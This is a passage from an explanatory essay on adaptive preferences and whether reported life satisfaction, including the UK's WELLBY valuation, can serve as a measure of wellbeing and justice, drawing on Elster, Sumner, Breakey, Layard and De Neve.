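# Adaptive preferences and satisfaction as a measure of justice

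## How lowered expectations raise a satisfaction score

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because the alternatives were, or seemed, out of reach. The standard illustration is Aesop's fable in which a hungry fox cannot reach ripe grapes high on a vine and goes away saying they are sour. The French poet La Fontaine ended his version by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

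The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named the phenomenon in *Sour Grapes* (1983). Its third chapter (2016 edition) opens with La Fontaine's lines about the fox and the grapes, which Elster uses to raise a problem for utilitarianism, the view that the right action or policy is the one that produces the most wellbeing. If all that counts is whether individuals get what they want, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he thought them sour anyway. But he thought them sour only because he was sure he could not have them. Elster doubts that a preference formed this way can justify the fox's going without.

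Someone who grows up with poor schooling, low pay or few legal rights may stop wanting anything better, and then tell an interviewer that life is fine. The dispute is over whether this kind of contentment counts as redress, which means ending a wrong, restoring what the victim lost, compensating the victim or acknowledging the wrong.

The fable doesn't quite fit as an illustration, as the philosopher Richard Holton notes in the preface to Elster's book. The fox is mistaken when he calls the grapes sour, and a single taste would correct him. Suppose instead that he knows they are sweet but has stopped wanting them, or even wants not to eat them. A desire not to eat them is satisfied for as long as they stay on the vine. This version is much harder to deal with, because the fox has made no mistake that anyone could point out to him.

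### What being well off consists in

Whether the fox has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually group the answers into three kinds, which Roger Crisp describes in the *Well-Being* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the view its simplest form, measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. By that measure, the fox's change of heart does him some good because it spares him frustration, but he is still hungry and misses the pleasure of eating. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their actually doing it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, which suggests there is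 more to a good life than how it feels. Crisp thinks philosophers now dismiss hedonism too quickly because of this one case.

Desire theories hold that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. They can easily handle the experience machine, since a person plugged into it who wanted to write a novel has not written one. But they are dominant today for a more practical reason. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, meaning a person's ranking of one option above another, which they could infer from choices. From those rankings they built utility functions, which assign higher numbers to the options a person prefers. Writers on adaptive preferences use "utility" more loosely, to mean pleasure, happiness or the fulfilment of desire, depending on which they take as the measure of how well off someone is.

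On the simplest desire theory, the fox who has stopped wanting grapes loses nothing. Some theorists try to avoid this result by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Crisp describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. Given the chance to work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he stays, because he has no conception of either life. He might well be better off outside, and an informed-desire theorist can agree, since he might want to leave if he knew what he was turning down. But Crisp adds that, on a desire theory, the person must actually have the desire. Giving people something they would want only if they knew more fulfils no desire of theirs and so does them no good. An informed-desire theorist can therefore recommend informing the monk, but cannot say that he gains by leaving while he still wants to stay.

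Objective-list theories name certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, as good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If nourishment is on the list, the fox is worse off without the grapes, whatever he thinks of them. Critics call such theories élitist. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the listed items benefit people only when they also enjoy or want them, but then a fox who no longer wants the grapes again counts as no worse off without them. Crisp points out that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so someone can believe that a contented person is missing something good and also believe that nobody may force it on them.

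Welfarism, the view that how good a state of affairs is depends only on how well off the people in it are, extends the argument from individual lives to public policy. Welfarists can accept any of the three theories, and one who believes in an objective list has no reason to think the fox's contentment settles how well off it is. Concluding that a satisfied population has nothing left to complain about requires assuming both that satisfaction is a good guide to how well off people are and that nothing else affects whether their treatment is acceptable. Critics of satisfaction as a measure deny one or both of these assumptions.

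### Two ways to raise a score

Governments usually use surveys to measure subjective wellbeing, which is how people feel and how they rate their own lives. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices from an organisation of mostly rich countries, divides it into three components. Life evaluation is a considered judgement on one's life or some part of it. Affect is a person's feelings, usually at a particular time. Eudaimonia is the sense that one is living well, for instance that the things one does are worthwhile. By 2023 nearly nine in ten OECD countries were asking representative samples of their households about life satisfaction, and over half included some measure of subjective wellbeing in their national wellbeing initiatives. Some of those initiatives have informed budgets, and analysts have used the data to supplement cost-benefit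 analysis. The OECD recommends the scores as a complement to objective measures of progress, which allows for the two to differ.

A satisfaction metric is any score built from reported satisfaction, approval or fulfilled wants that someone uses to judge a policy or train a system. An invented example shows how such a score can respond to expectations. A household has running water for 4 hours a day and thinks that 10 hours is normal. Its satisfaction score is ten times what it has divided by what it expects:

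score = 10 × (hours supplied ÷ hours thought normal)

Suppose a household's satisfaction score is ten times the hours of water it receives, divided by the hours it considers normal. A household that receives 4 hours and considers 10 normal has a score of 4. The water company can raise the score to 8 by doubling the supply to 8 hours. It can also raise the score to 8 with a publicity campaign, which may well be cheaper, that persuades the household that 5 hours is normal, even though the household still receives only 4.

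| What happens | Hours supplied | Hours thought normal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| The company supplies more water | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| The campaign lowers expectations | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Supply and expectations both double | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| Expectations sink to match supply | 4 | 4 | 10 |

An official who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the extra water or the campaign raised them. Because the score is a ratio, doubling the supply always has the same effect as halving the expectation. The score can also miss a real improvement. In the fourth row, the household has twice as much water as before, but its score is unchanged because it has learned that other districts get 20 hours. In the last row, expectations have fallen to match the supply, so the score is a perfect 10. It would be 10 whenever the two match, whether the household gets one hour of water a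 day or twenty. In Holton's summary, Elster argued that if preferences were infinitely adaptive, any policy would satisfy people, so the aim of satisfying them would give no guidance on what to do.

This difficulty arises whenever people answer partly by comparing their lives with a standard that can change while their conditions stay the same. It does not depend on the exact formula, so it remains even though real respondents do not calculate a ratio and many things besides expectations affect their answers.

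### Changed desires, changed feelings and changed scales

An expectation is a belief about what is normal. When the household's expectations fall, its members' desires or feelings may change, or they may only use the survey scale differently. Discussions of adaptation often fail to distinguish between these changes.

The family may no longer want water in the evenings, and would not sign up for a longer supply even if the company offered one free. If the shortage caused this change, the family has an adaptive preference. People can also deliberately change what they want, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster calls this character planning, and distinguishes it from the fox's case, in which the fox's desire changes without the fox noticing.

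The family may instead go on wanting 10 hours of water but stop minding that they get less. Dry taps that used to spoil an evening no longer bother them, though they would still take the longer supply at once. This is hedonic adaptation, the return of feelings towards their earlier level after circumstances improve or worsen.

The family's score may also have risen only because they now use the scale differently. They may want the water as much as ever and be just as annoyed without it, but have heard of a district that gets one hour a day and now reserve the low numbers for cases like that. This is a scale shift, a change in what a person means by a number on a survey scale without a matching change in how they feel. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, a study of Dutch happiness surveys, repeats a medical example from the US National Research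 Council. A person with chronic pain rated it at 7 out of 10 on average. After going through the worse pain of a kidney stone, the same person rated the same chronic pain at 5, which could be mistaken for relief.

Most statistical work on life satisfaction assumes that such shifts matter little. In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) list three standard assumptions: that the steps on the scale are equal in size, that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and that a person's 7 means the same from one year to the next. They interviewed respondents at length about how they chose their answers and, as their title indicates, found evidence against taking the numbers at face value.

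Health researchers ran into the same difficulty with patients whose ratings of their own lives changed during an illness. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* defines "response shift" as a change in a patient's internal standards (recalibration), in how much different parts of life matter to them (reprioritization), or in what they take "quality of life" to mean (reconceptualization). Recalibration is the same thing as a scale shift, while reprioritization is closer to a change of desire. A patient who can no longer walk far and comes to care more about family may be accurately reporting that her life now suits her better, and it would be wrong to correct her answer as a measurement error.

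These changes are hard to separate in actual patients. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 health studies that used qualitative methods, found that all 14 inferred some response shift, and that changes in priorities and changes in concept commonly occurred together. Patients recalibrated by comparing themselves with their own earlier health or with people in poorer health. Some had to change their goals because the effects of treatment were so severe, which is close to the fox's situation.

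A single satisfaction score cannot tell the three apart, but different questions can help. Offering the household a longer supply tests what it wants. Asking its members how they felt at each point of the previous day measures their feelings more directly. Asking whether life is better or worse than a year ago, alongside the usual score, can reveal a scale shift, although memory is fallible.

It is easy to guess wrong about which change has taken place, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports doing in *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill* (2008). Researchers had found that life satisfaction in prosperous countries changed very little over fifty years of rising living standards. The usual explanation was a "hedonic treadmill", on which people get used to better conditions and feel no better than before. Kahneman suspected an "aspiration treadmill" instead, on which people do feel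 better but also come to expect more, so their satisfaction ratings stay flat, as in the fourth row of the table. If he was right, circumstances such as income should affect people's daily feelings more than their reported satisfaction. His team asked substantial samples of women to reconstruct a day in detail and report their feelings in each episode. Income, education and marital status all affected daily feelings less than they affected satisfaction, and Kahneman gave the idea up. The finding concerns standards that rise with good fortune, and it does not settle what happens to people whose standards have fallen through deprivation. It still gives reason not to assume that a changed standard explains a puzzling score.

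The case for redress depends heavily on which change has occurred. If the household has only changed how it uses the scale, its satisfaction has not risen, so even someone who thinks only satisfaction matters would see no improvement. If its members have stopped minding, a hedonist has to count that as a real gain. If they have stopped wanting more water, a desire theorist has to say that they no longer lack anything they want. Philosophers mainly dispute these last two cases, in which the contentment is genuine.

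### Four positions

Those who defend measuring satisfaction argue that people are the best judges of their own lives, and that an official who sets their reports aside is replacing their values with the official's own. Elster objects that wants people formed because their options were closed cannot justify keeping those options closed. Another objection is that contented people can still fall badly short in capability, meaning what a person is really able to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. The objection from justice is that a wrong gives its victim a claim against whoever is responsible, and the victim's contentment does not settle that claim, even if the victim is a slave with no wish to be free.

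## The case for taking satisfaction as the measure

Health matters because people feel awful when they are ill. Income, respect and peace also matter because of how they affect people's experience of their lives. But how people feel simply matters, and nobody can give a further reason why. The economists Layard and De Neve (2023) conclude in *The Case for Wellbeing* that wellbeing is the only thing good for its own sake, and that governments should aim to produce as much of it as they can.

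Anyone who values freedom for its own sake can reply that the chain of reasons might just as well stop at freedom. Layard and De Neve answer by challenging critics to name a better goal. They think a government needs a single goal, because with several it has no consistent way to choose between a policy that does better on health and one that does better on income.

Some utilitarian philosophers hold a stricter version of the view, on which pleasure is the only good and everyone's pleasure counts equally. Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek are its best-known living defenders. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) discuss with their critics why a stranger's happiness should count as much as one's own. They argue that natural selection would have led people to believe in looking after themselves whether or not that belief was true, which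 is a reason to distrust it. Belief in universal benevolence is much harder to explain this way. If they are right, there is good reason to add up everyone's happiness, though happiness may not be the only thing worth adding up.

A life satisfaction score records a person's judgement of her own life, which is not quite the same as her pleasure. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) distinguishes feelings, desires and judgements as three kinds of mental state. Hedonism and desire theories cover the first two, which leaves room for a theory based on judgements. Layard and De Neve instead treat satisfaction as one way of finding out how people feel, and rely on it mainly because hour-by-hour feelings are hard to collect over the long periods that matter for social policy. A strict hedonist has to treat the score as indirect evidence of feelings, and the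 two can differ, since Kahneman found that income affects satisfaction more than it affects daily feelings.

### Leaving the weighing to the person

When an interviewer asks "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", each respondent weighs health, income, schooling and so on for herself and reports the result. Layard and De Neve call this democratic, because no analyst imposes weights on anyone. If a government instead combined these things into an index, somebody would have to decide how much a year of school counts against a shorter wait for surgery.

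The philosopher Wayne Sumner gives a deeper reason for deferring to the respondent. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) understands welfare as how well a life is going for the person living it, judged by her own priorities. A life can be admirable or useful without going well in this sense. He also asks whether people would value honesty or using their talents so highly if they were sure that these would never make anyone's life better. If they would not, then even these goods are important because of their contribution to welfare.

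People almost certainly know better than an official how their own lives feel, but they may know much less about how they would feel in a life they have never had. Wellbeing economists partly avoid this problem by asking people only how satisfied they are, then comparing those who have a job, or a park nearby, with otherwise similar people who do not. But adaptation can distort the comparison. If people who lack something have stopped minding, the gap in satisfaction will be small, and the analyst will conclude that the thing they lack is not worth much.

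### What the answers predict

Layard and De Neve offer several kinds of evidence that the answers are more than noise. When researchers asked people the same questions two weeks apart, their answers had a correlation of 0.55 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for the balance of good and bad feelings (1 would mean perfect agreement). People's ratings of their own happiness also agree fairly well with ratings by friends and colleagues. And when researchers put equally hot pads on people's legs, those who reported more pain also showed more activity in the relevant part of the brain.

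Satisfaction scores also help to predict who will quit a job, who will divorce and how long people will live. The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report* (2026), which Layard and De Neve co-wrote, found in data from 1996 to 2025 that higher wellbeing raises the governing party's share of the vote, beyond the effect of the usual economic measures.

This is good evidence that satisfaction scores are not meaningless, but weaker evidence that they capture what adaptation may hide. A worker who has given up hope of anything better may report being satisfied and also stay in her job, so her score would predict her behaviour whether she was happy or only resigned. Longevity is a better test, since resignation does not keep anyone healthy, but an average link between satisfaction and long life is compatible with many contented people being in poor health. Fabian and colleagues' interviews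 also cast doubt on Layard and De Neve's assumptions about how people use the scale.

### The WELLBY

Using satisfaction as a common scale can change what a government thinks important. Layard and De Neve report that income differences explain about 2% of the variation in life satisfaction within countries, while mental health, physical health and relationships together explain about 20%. A finance ministry that looked only at money would miss the factors that explain more of the variation.

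To turn satisfaction into an objective, economists use a unit called the WELLBY, or wellbeing-year. One WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Suppose that a befriending scheme raises the satisfaction of 200 isolated pensioners by half a point for two years, and that a new bus service raises the satisfaction of 5,000 villagers by 0.02 of a point over the same period:

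befriending: 200 people × 0.5 points × 2 years = 200 WELLBYs

buses: 5,000 people × 0.02 points × 2 years = 200 WELLBYs

The two schemes have little in common, but an official can treat their benefits as equal and choose the cheaper one. For longer projects, Layard and De Neve would discount later benefits at about 1.5% a year because the future is uncertain.

The British Treasury also puts a price on the unit. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* gives the recommended value as £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. Each scheme in the example would be worth £2.6 million at the recommended value, with a range from £2 million to £3.2 million. A background paper for the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* sets the lower figure to fit the value the Treasury already used for a year of life in full health, and takes the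 upper figure from research on what people would pay for a change in life satisfaction. The paper also recommends a linear conversion, so that a rise from 2 to 3 is worth the same as a rise from 8 to 9.

That price dates from 2021 and still stands. Departments must follow the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) when they propose significant public spending. Its February 2026 edition defines the WELLBY but refers officials to the separate wellbeing guidance for the value. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she cited the 2021 document and the new Green Book and announced no revision.

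The Treasury does not go as far as Layard and De Neve. In its Green Book, it lists justice, security and the environment as parts of social value alongside wellbeing, and tells officials to weigh benefits they cannot price and consider who receives them. But the WELLBY calculation itself does not depend on how people became more satisfied. If a campaign like the water company's raised the villagers' scores by 0.02 of a point by teaching them not to expect a bus, it would also produce 200 WELLBYs. Layard and De Neve accept the principle behind this result, since they hold that the ultimate test of a society is "how happy people are (irrespective of how they became so)".

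### Giving up wants that cannot be met

The argument for changing what one wants is old, and the philosopher Breakey applies it to the modern debate in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010). The Stoics and Epicureans, the two main schools of Greek ethics after Aristotle, held that happiness depends on the fit between what people want and what they can get. Buddhist teachers similarly trace suffering to craving.

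Breakey draws from the ancient texts four ways a hopeless desire does harm. The person is disappointed each time she fails. She is anxious in the meantime, because she cannot control the outcome. Wanting can itself be unpleasant, like an itch. And the desire can take time and effort away from others that she could have fulfilled. Someone who gets over a former lover escapes all four harms, and few people would tell her that she has deceived herself.

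Breakey calls this change "Hellenistic Adaptation". It covers more than Elster's character planning, since it can be deliberate or largely unconscious. The person must really stop wanting the thing, and must do so because wanting it made her unhappy. The fox's mistaken belief about the grapes does not count. A person who still wants something but has learned that nothing she does will help, or that her wishes do not matter, is resigned and unhappy, and has not adapted in Breakey's sense.

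Breakey also thinks that this kind of adaptation can make people freer. The Stoic Epictetus taught that whoever controls the things you want is your master, so wanting less from other people gives them less power over you. Elster allows that a deliberate Stoic regimen can be autonomous, meaning that the person sets her own ends. Breakey extends this to someone who burns old photographs or tells herself to make the best of things, since she is also shaping what she wants. Donald Bruckner defends adapted preferences that the person would endorse on reflection, which further supports Breakey's view.

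The case is strongest when nobody could remove the obstacle to what a person wants. A widow cannot have her husband back, and it would be cruel to insist that she go on wanting him. A law against women owning land is an obstacle that one farmer's wife cannot remove, so she may be wise to stop wanting land she will never get, but the legislature that passed the law could repeal it.

Breakey accepts a limit of this kind. An adapted preference gives its holder a genuine reason to accept or refuse what happens to her, but it gives no good reason for allocating resources or opportunities to others. The farmer's wife had reason to adapt because of her own situation, which her daughter may not share. His defence therefore gives little support to a government that uses average satisfaction to decide which opportunities to provide.

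### Replies to the case of the contented poor

Imagine a woman whose family kept her out of school and who has never been allowed to work for pay. She tells an interviewer that her satisfaction is 8 out of 10. Those who take satisfaction as the measure can respond to her case in several ways.

They can accept that she is well off. This is the simplest reply and best fits Layard and De Neve's view that how people became happy does not matter. A hedonist can add that outsiders are bad judges of such cases. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, borrows an argument from the philosopher Fred Feldman to suggest that people doubt the happiness of a happy slave because they struggle to imagine his life from the inside.

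On this reply, there is still a reason to offer the woman schooling if it would raise her satisfaction from 8 to 9. If it would leave her at 8, there is no reason to offer it for her own sake, and if it would raise her expectations and lower her score to 7, there is a reason not to. Layard and De Neve prefer to give extra weight to people with low wellbeing, but that does not help her, because at 8 she would have lower priority than a millionaire with a low score.

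Layard and De Neve argue that adaptation hardly weakens the case for helping the poor, because the rich adapt too. Suppose a transfer of money at first raises a poor person's satisfaction by 1 point and lowers a rich person's by 0.4. If getting used to the change halves both effects, the poor person gains 0.5, the rich person loses 0.2, and the transfer is still worthwhile. But the argument works only if both adapt to a similar degree. If the gain shrank to 0.2 while the loss stayed at 0.4, the same reasoning would count against the transfer. Layard and De Neve add that researchers find little evidence of adaptation to income once they allow for people comparing themselves with others. They would also give priority to hardships that people find hard or impossible to get used to, such as chronic pain, imprisonment, indignity and intolerable noise. A hardship that people do get used to would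 then get lower priority, even if it was just as unfair.

Another response is to deny that the woman is really content. Breakey makes this argument about Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage whom the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women have to put up with it. Breakey points out that she had not come to prefer it, so a utilitarian can count her suffering in full and reject her belief that it does not matter. The reply works well in her case, but some people in bad conditions may be as happy as they say. It also weakens the argument that people know their own lives best, because if the woman who answers 8 is not really content, the official must find out how she is in some other way and trust that over her answer.

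John Stuart Mill distinguished happiness from contentment, and *Capability, Happiness and Adaptation in Sen and J. S. Mill* (2006) presents this as one way for a utilitarian to deal with adaptation. On Mill's view, happiness partly consists in using certain capabilities, including the higher faculties, so a person who never gets to use them can be contented without being happy. This answers the case, but it brings Mill close to the critics who measure wellbeing by what people are able to do. Layard and De Neve cannot easily use this answer, because they reject his ranking of pleasures, which they think confuses means with ends.

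Defenders of satisfaction can also look beyond the woman's present feelings. Her contentment may be fragile, since she will have no way of earning a living if her husband dies. Breakey cites a similar case from Epictetus, who said that men flatter girls from the age of fourteen, so the girls put all their hopes in their looks. Breakey suggests that they may not know what else could make them happy, or how briefly this source of happiness will last. A person's contentment can also harm others, for instance if the woman brings up her daughters to expect no schooling. Gallup World Poll surveys show that people are more satisfied when their fellow citizens' needs are met as well as their own.

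These are often good reasons for reform, and a WELLBY calculation that covers enough people and enough years can include them. But they make the case for reform depend on side effects, so if the woman's contentment is secure and harms nobody else, her lack of schooling does not count as a problem.

Sumner replies by counting a person's happiness as welfare only when it is authentic. As Petersen explains the theory, which Sumner set out in a 1996 book, authentic happiness must be both informed and autonomous. A person is well enough informed when no further information would change how she evaluates her life. She is autonomous when her satisfaction is not the product of something like coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. Sumner's examples of people who lack this autonomy include the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife. He thinks their problem is that "they have never had the opportunity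 to form their own values at all", not that their values are wrong.

This explains better than the other replies why the woman's 8 looks suspicious, without relying on a list of things that everyone ought to want. Sumner also takes reports at face value unless there is evidence that the person is misinformed or not autonomous, so his view does not let officials overrule whomever they like. Even so, somebody has to decide whose answers to discount. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* argues that sorting sound attitudes from flawed ones is hard in itself, and harder still to square with giving each person the final say on her own life. The standard life satisfaction question does not distinguish between them, and a statistician who discounted the woman's 8 would have no other number to replace it.

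Petersen objects to the information condition with a different kind of case. A man points a gun at you, counts to ten and walks away, and the gun turns out to be a toy. Your terror rested on a false belief, so on Sumner's theory it did not make you worse off at the time, which is hard to accept. The theory faces a further problem when combined with welfarism, the view that only welfare matters morally. If only authentic happiness counts as welfare, then making someone very happy on the basis of a false belief has no moral value.

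Sumner's conditions also don't rule out every contented person in terrible circumstances. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus was born into slavery. A slave who knew what freedom was like, had formed his own values and was satisfied with his life on Stoic principles would meet both conditions, so Sumner would have to count him as well off.

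## The objection from how desires are formed

Sumner's theory discounts satisfaction when a person never had the chance to form her own values. Elster had raised a similar worry in a 1982 essay, *Sour grapes*, which he reworked as a chapter of his 1983 book. He aims it at every form of utilitarianism, and at any other theory that bases what people should get on what they want.

Suppose a landowner fences off an orchard, and after some years the villagers outside no longer care for fruit. The landowner points out that nobody wants to come in, so the fence costs nobody anything. Elster's argument against him has three steps:

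1. The landowner uses the villagers' wants to justify the fence.
2. The fence caused those wants.
3. So the wants cannot justify the fence.

The last step follows because the same reasoning would have supported the opposite arrangement. If the gate had stayed open, the villagers would still have wanted fruit, and that desire would have counted in favour of letting them in. Reasoning that supports whichever arrangement is already in place gives no reason to choose one over the other.

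This conclusion is modest because it allows that the landowner may have some other defence, for instance that the trees are diseased, and that the villagers may be perfectly happy. But the argument applies to more than utilitarianism. Elster thinks the problem could also arise for John Rawls, who measured people's shares by goods such as income instead of by their satisfaction. If one share contains more of one good and another contains more of a different good, Rawls has to consult preferences to compare them, and those preferences may have adapted.

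The argument is much less effective against Layard and De Neve, who think happiness is good whatever produced it and so do not need the villagers' wants to justify anything. To answer them, Elster has to show that something besides happiness matters, which he tries to do with an example about the Industrial Revolution.

### Other ways in which wants change

Elster calls a preference adaptive only if it changed without the person noticing, and he carefully distinguishes such changes from others that look similar. Many later writers use the term more broadly, for any preference that responds to what is available.

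In character planning, a person acts on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. The fox has no such desire, and a psychological drive removes the tension of wanting what he cannot have.

Elster thinks adaptation and character planning often differ in their results too. Adaptation tends to overshoot, so that people end up wanting less than they could get. It also tends to involve belittling what is out of reach, while someone who plans her character tries to see more good in what she has. A man in a disappointing marriage may dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he may learn to appreciate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Either will relieve his frustration, but appreciating her also gives him more to enjoy. These are only tendencies, and Elster concedes that one generally has to look at how a want came about to know which process produced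 it.

Deliberately changing one's desires can also go badly. In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, Zimmerman (2003) worries that Elster cannot separate character planning from self-abnegation, in which a person whose options have shrunk drastically tries to get rid of the desires that now make her unhappy. A prisoner who trains herself to want nothing outside her cell has planned her character in Elster's sense, but her contentment seems no better a reason to keep her there than the fox's contentment is to keep the grapes from him.

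Learning from experience also changes what people want, and Elster does not object to this. He discusses a farm labourer who could earn more in a factory but would rather stay in the countryside. The economist Amartya Sen had suggested that such reluctance might not last after the move. If the labourer moves and comes to prefer the city, he may have learned what city life is like, or he may only have resigned himself to it. In the first case his new preference deserves more weight than the old one, because he now knows both ways of life.

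In precommitment, people restrict their options to fit what they already want, whereas adaptive preferences form to fit the options people have. Some couples, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. But both processes can occur in the same marriage, since a couple who married for love may later stay in love only because leaving is difficult. Elster also distinguishes cause from effect in politics. People under a harsh ruler may invent an ideology that glorifies him, but it does not follow that they created their own oppression.

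Finally, other people may shape a person's wants on purpose. The political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme form of power is to get others to have the desires you want them to have. Elster condemns this kind of manipulation but doubts that it explains much contentment among the oppressed. In his view, rulers benefit when their subjects want little, but the subjects come to want little because they could not bear constant frustration. He even says that rulers can instil useful values in their subjects only if they are not trying to. That looks too strong, since advertisers set out to change what people want and often succeed. The water company's publicity campaign would be manipulation, while a household that stopped wanting evening water without any campaign would have an adaptive preference.

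### Two tests

Elster suggests sending the labourer back to the countryside to find out whether he has learned something or only got used to the city. If he soon prefers the countryside again, his preferences merely follow his situation. If he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something. Elster admits that the test is imperfect. An addict's preferences may also fail to reverse, and further experience can reverse what someone has learned.

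This distinction matters because a utilitarian who wants to respect informed preferences can let people try out alternatives before deciding. Elster accepts this up to a point, though he thinks people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would end up better informed and with less character. But trying things out does not help if people always come to prefer the city when they live there and the countryside when they live there instead. A planner might as well ignore such preferences.

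His other test is whether the person was free to do otherwise. If someone wants to do something and knows they are free to do it or not, a lack of alternatives cannot have produced the want. A household that takes 4 hours of water when it could have 10 on the same terms passes this test, but one that wants 4 hours and can only get 4 fails it.

Passing the test rules out adaptation but not other bad influences, such as manipulation. Failing it does not show whether a preference is adaptive, because a devout villager in a country with one legal religion might have chosen the same faith anywhere. Elster therefore also looks for indirect evidence. If a person wants many things that she is not free to have, her wants do not seem to depend on her options, which makes it more likely that the wants she can satisfy are also her own. Adaptation is a greater concern when people have few options and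 want nothing beyond them.

Both tests are hard to use on people who have been deprived all their lives. A family that has never had more than 4 hours of water has no earlier preference to return to. An official could learn what the family would want under better conditions by supplying 10 hours for a few years, but would have to provide the extra water before knowing whether the family would want it.

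### The villagers and the factory

Elster tests utilitarianism by asking whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the British people who lived through it, a question historians have long debated. He imagines three states of society: village life before industry, the industrial society that replaced it, and a more prosperous industrial society in which people share more of the benefits. The villagers, who have known nothing else, rank village life highest. When industry arrives, their wants grow faster than their means. They would not go back, but they now want the third society, and they are more frustrated than they were in the village.

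These invented figures show one villager's utility in each state:

| | Village life | Industrial society | More prosperous industrial society |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her wants before industry | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| By her wants after industry | 2 | 4 | 9 |

She starts at 7 and ends at 4, but once her wants have changed, going back would put her at 2.

An ordinal utilitarian, who uses only people's rankings, cannot say whether industry was a good thing, because the villager prefers village life before the change and industry afterwards. A cardinal utilitarian, who adds up amounts of utility, can answer. The villager's utility has fallen from 7 to 4, so if the others are like her, it would have been better to leave the village alone.

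Elster finds this answer unacceptable. He denies that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. He argues that nobody wants a government to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and that people who adapt to their conditions are tranquillising themselves. More frustration than is good for people's happiness may be worth having, in his view, if they cannot start to form their own wants without it. He also believes that happiness requires some frustration, but he does not rest his argument on that, since a utilitarian could plan for the best amount. Nor does he claim that people should pursue ever more goods.

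The freedom test gives some support to this reading. Before industry, the villager wanted village life and had no alternative, so her preference may have been adaptive. Afterwards she wants a society she cannot have, which suggests that her wants no longer follow her options. The reversibility test supports Elster less. If she went back to the village and after a few years ranked it first again, her preference for industry would look like another adjustment to her surroundings. Elster supposes that she would be miserable without the new things, but he does not say for how long.

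The economist Philippe Mongin points out in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991) that Elster's criteria of autonomy conflict in the villager example. Elster had tentatively proposed that an autonomous person's ranking of two options should never flip when her options change. When the fox gives up on grapes, for example, he should not also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. A free man breaks this rule if he would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside would rather be a guard than be free. The villager's ranking of village life and industry flips too, so by this rule she has not become autonomous. Elster can reply that wanting something out of reach is sufficient evidence of autonomy by itself. But then the rule against flips is not a general requirement, and it could hardly be one, since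 people who learn from experience often reverse their rankings.

Mongin also doubts that the villagers could have ranked an industrial society before anyone had seen one. In the table, the 7 and the 4 are scores for lives the villager led, while her earlier scores for the two industrial societies are for lives she could not have known. This is a serious problem for Elster's case against ordinal utilitarianism, which depends on those earlier rankings. It is less of a problem for his case against cardinal utilitarianism, which needs only the 7 and the 4.

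Elster admits a gap in the argument. The workers may have been frustrated because they had unrealistic hopes, in which case a utilitarian could discount their frustration as the product of a mistake. A study of American soldiers found that those in services with better chances of promotion were more frustrated about promotion. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes raised by frequent promotions. Elster suggests that soldiers may instead have begun to want promotion only once it was common and fair enough to be worth wanting. He doubts that anyone can easily separate the two explanations, because people who want something badly also tend to overestimate their chances of getting it.

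Even without this gap, the example will not persuade everyone, since Layard and De Neve could accept that the villagers were better off at 7. But Elster shows that anyone who thinks autonomy matters at all, apart from its effects on happiness, cannot take satisfaction as the only measure. He adds that even a perfect measure of satisfaction might give the same reading for a resigned person and for one who had got what she autonomously wanted. He concludes that "ethics needs history", meaning that we have to know how people came to want what they want. Records of their preferences over time would help, since someone whose wants keep changing with her options is probably adapting, but he regards this as a crude guide.

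Elster considers another remedy that he credits to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Citizens would discuss the public good until they agreed, rather than adding up the preferences they already have. Elster objects that decisions often have to be made before everyone agrees, and that people in a minority tend to go along with the majority simply because disagreeing is uncomfortable. A unanimous vote would therefore need the same scrutiny as villagers' satisfaction with their lives.

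### What exactly goes wrong

Elster admits that he cannot define an autonomous want. He can list ways people lose autonomy, but he is not confident that a want is autonomous just because none of them produced it. Later philosophers have tried to say more exactly what is wrong with the fox's preference.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, finds the fault in the preferences the fox ends up with. Unlike sour grapes, character planning leaves a person with preferences that fit together. For example, a woman who has always valued interesting work over short hours might be turned down for an interesting job and then decide that she prefers the dull job she already has. If she still thinks interesting work matters more, she has changed her preference between the two jobs without changing her reasons. If she had planned her character, she would have reconsidered how much work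 should matter in her life, and her reasons would support her new preference.

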